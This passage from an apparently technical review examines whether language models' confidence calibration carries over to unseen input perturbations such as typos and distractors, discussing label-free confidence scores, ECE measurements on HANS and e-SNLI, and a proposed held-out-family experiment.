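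All of this concerns rejection, which transfers more easily than calibration. A model can reject an unfamiliar input by lowering its confidence below a threshold, but to be calibrated, its confidence has to match its accuracy on a family of perturbations it has never trained on. Suppose a model is 88% accurate on one unseen family of edits and 50% accurate on another. If it reports 70% confidence on every unfamiliar input, it will be 18 points underconfident on the first family and 20 points overconfident on the second. Stutz and colleagues measured errors among the images that the model did not reject, so their results don't show how large such gaps were.

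AugMix improved calibration on image corruptions left out of its training, but probably mostly by raising accuracy, which can carry over without the model learning to judge its own uncertainty. Ordinary adversarial training transferred less well in Grabinski and colleagues' comparison, where it was better at separating right answers from wrong ones only under gradient-based attacks. A calibration certificate covers untried attacks, but only if they are small.

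### Testing confidence without correct answers

Most of these tests need to know which answers are right, and developers seldom have that information for the strange inputs that users send. Xia and colleagues propose three scores that don't need it. The first is robustness, the comparison across prompts mentioned earlier. Let $c_i(t)$ be the confidence on question $i$ with prompt $t$, and let $T_i$ contain the original prompt and every other prompt that leads to an equivalent answer. Then

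$$\text{robustness}=1-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\text{Std}\bigl\{c_i(t):t\in T_i\bigr\}.$$

Stability uses the same formula with a single prompt and several sampled answers, and looks at the largest group of answers with the same meaning. Sensitivity measures whether confidence changes when the meaning does. If $A_i$ is the largest group of equivalent answers, $B_i$ the smallest, and $\Delta$ the average difference in confidence between the members of two groups,

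$$\text{sensitivity}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\bigl|\Delta(A_i,B_i)-\Delta(A_i,A_i)\bigr|.$$

Suppose a model names the Seine twice, with confidences of 0.8 and 0.7, and the Loire once, with 0.3. The standard deviation within the Seine group is 0.05, so stability is 1 − 0.05 = 0.95. The average difference in confidence is 0.45 between the groups and 0.05 within the Seine group, counting each answer's zero difference from itself, so sensitivity is 0.45 − 0.05 = 0.40.

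These three scores could help with unseen perturbations, because a developer can calculate them on real misspelt or oddly formatted questions without marking any answers. The developer still needs a second model to judge which answers are equivalent. If robustness is much lower on a new family of perturbations than on familiar ones, something about the new family is affecting the confidence estimate.

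A high score is harder to interpret. Robustness leaves out every prompt that changes the answer, so a question on which all the other prompts changed the answer would count as perfectly robust. Calibration is most likely to fail on such questions. Robustness is also an average, so it can hide large variation on a few questions. If confidence doesn't vary on nine questions in ten and has a standard deviation of 0.3 on the tenth, the score is still 0.97.

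Random confidence can score better on sensitivity than well-calibrated confidence. In the simulation by Xia and colleagues described earlier, a predictor that ignored the answer and chose a confidence of 0 or 1 at random had a sensitivity of 0.18, while one that correctly reported the difficulty of each question had a sensitivity of zero. The random predictor was worse calibrated, with an ECE of 0.33 compared with 0.01. Developers therefore have to read the three scores together, and they still need some marked answers to find out whether confidence matches accuracy.

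### How much damage ordinary models suffer

Protection against a new perturbation family matters only if that family harms calibration. Delaunay measured this for decision models that had not been specially trained for robustness. He describes five perturbation families, but three are typos at different rates (5%, 10% and 20% of the longer words). The other two are adding an irrelevant sentence and removing capitals and punctuation. He applied each to three datasets and asked each question in two forms, as a choice among options and as a true-or-false statement. This gave 30 changes in ECE for Tev1-0.8B, the smallest model.

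Only one of the 30 changes had a 95% interval that clearly excluded zero. This was a 6-point increase on HANS, a dataset of tricky sentence pairs, with typos in 10% of the words. If the perturbations had no effect on calibration, chance would produce one or two such results in 30.

These results don't show that the perturbations were harmless, because each dataset contributed only about 150 texts. On HANS with typos in 20% of the words, accuracy fell by 13 points in the multiple-choice form and 27% of the answers changed. ECE rose by 7 points (interval −1 to +15). A 7-point rise would matter a great deal to anyone using the model, but the test was too small to confirm it or rule it out.

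Typos may even improve calibration. In the true-or-false version of HANS, heavy typos lowered ECE slightly, though this change was also within the margin of error. The second sentence of a HANS pair reuses words from the first but may not follow from it. For example, "The dog behind the boys barked" doesn't mean that the boys barked. A model that relies on matching words will often be confident and wrong, and Delaunay suggests that the typos lowered ECE by disrupting the matches.

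Changing the dataset affected this model much more than any of the perturbations did. On clean text, its ECE was 3.7% on e-SNLI, an ordinary set of sentence pairs, and 21.3% on HANS, where it was right 66% of the time with an average confidence of 88%. Delaunay concludes that this shift mattered more than the perturbations for models of every size, but his clean-text figures don't support that for all the larger models. The 4-billion-parameter Tev1 had almost the same ECE on the two datasets (2.9% and 3.0%), and the 27-billion-parameter Clef was better calibrated on HANS than on e-SNLI (3.2% and 4.9%).

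A developer who can label some examples of a new perturbation family may not need the protection to carry over. When Delaunay fitted a temperature on part of HANS and tested it on the rest, Tev1-0.8B's ECE fell from 21.3% to 4.2%. The audit included only 300 HANS examples, so this took few labels. But the developer has to notice the new family first, and the correction is safe only if software can apply it to those inputs without changing the confidence on clean ones.

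### The missing test for language models

None of the language-model studies discussed so far trained on some perturbation families to improve calibration and then measured calibration on a family held out entirely. Several came close, and other studies may have run this test.

Pinneri and Louizos tested new writing styles, and Hejabi et al. tested new prompt templates, but both studies measured whether the model's answers agreed, not whether its confidence was justified. Li et al. and Damani et al. did measure calibration after changing how the prompt asked for confidence, and found that it got worse, but not drastically. Neither group tested changes to the question itself, which usually lower accuracy.

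Softer losses use no perturbed data, so every perturbation family is unseen for them. Yang and colleagues' attacks on text classifiers trained with label smoothing are therefore, in a sense, a held-out test, but the classifiers had learned nothing from perturbed data that could carry over.

The missing experiment would take fairly little compute with a small model. A developer could add stated confidence to a set of questions with known answers, train one model on character errors and paraphrases while holding out distractors, then repeat the training with a different family of perturbations held out. If both models gave confidences of around 80%, about 2,000 test questions per family would be enough to compare their gaps between confidence and accuracy to within 2.5 points. Testing both models on the same questions should narrow that margin.

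The choice of families would affect what the result means. A model trained on typos might learn to lower its confidence whenever it sees unusual spelling. That rule could carry over to missing accents or swapped letters, but it wouldn't help with a distractor such as a well-written passage that supports a wrong answer. Transfer from typos to distractors would be better evidence that the model had learned to judge its own reliability. Even then, researchers would need to check accuracy, because a model that gets more answers right on the held-out family can have a lower ECE even if its confidence hasn't changed.
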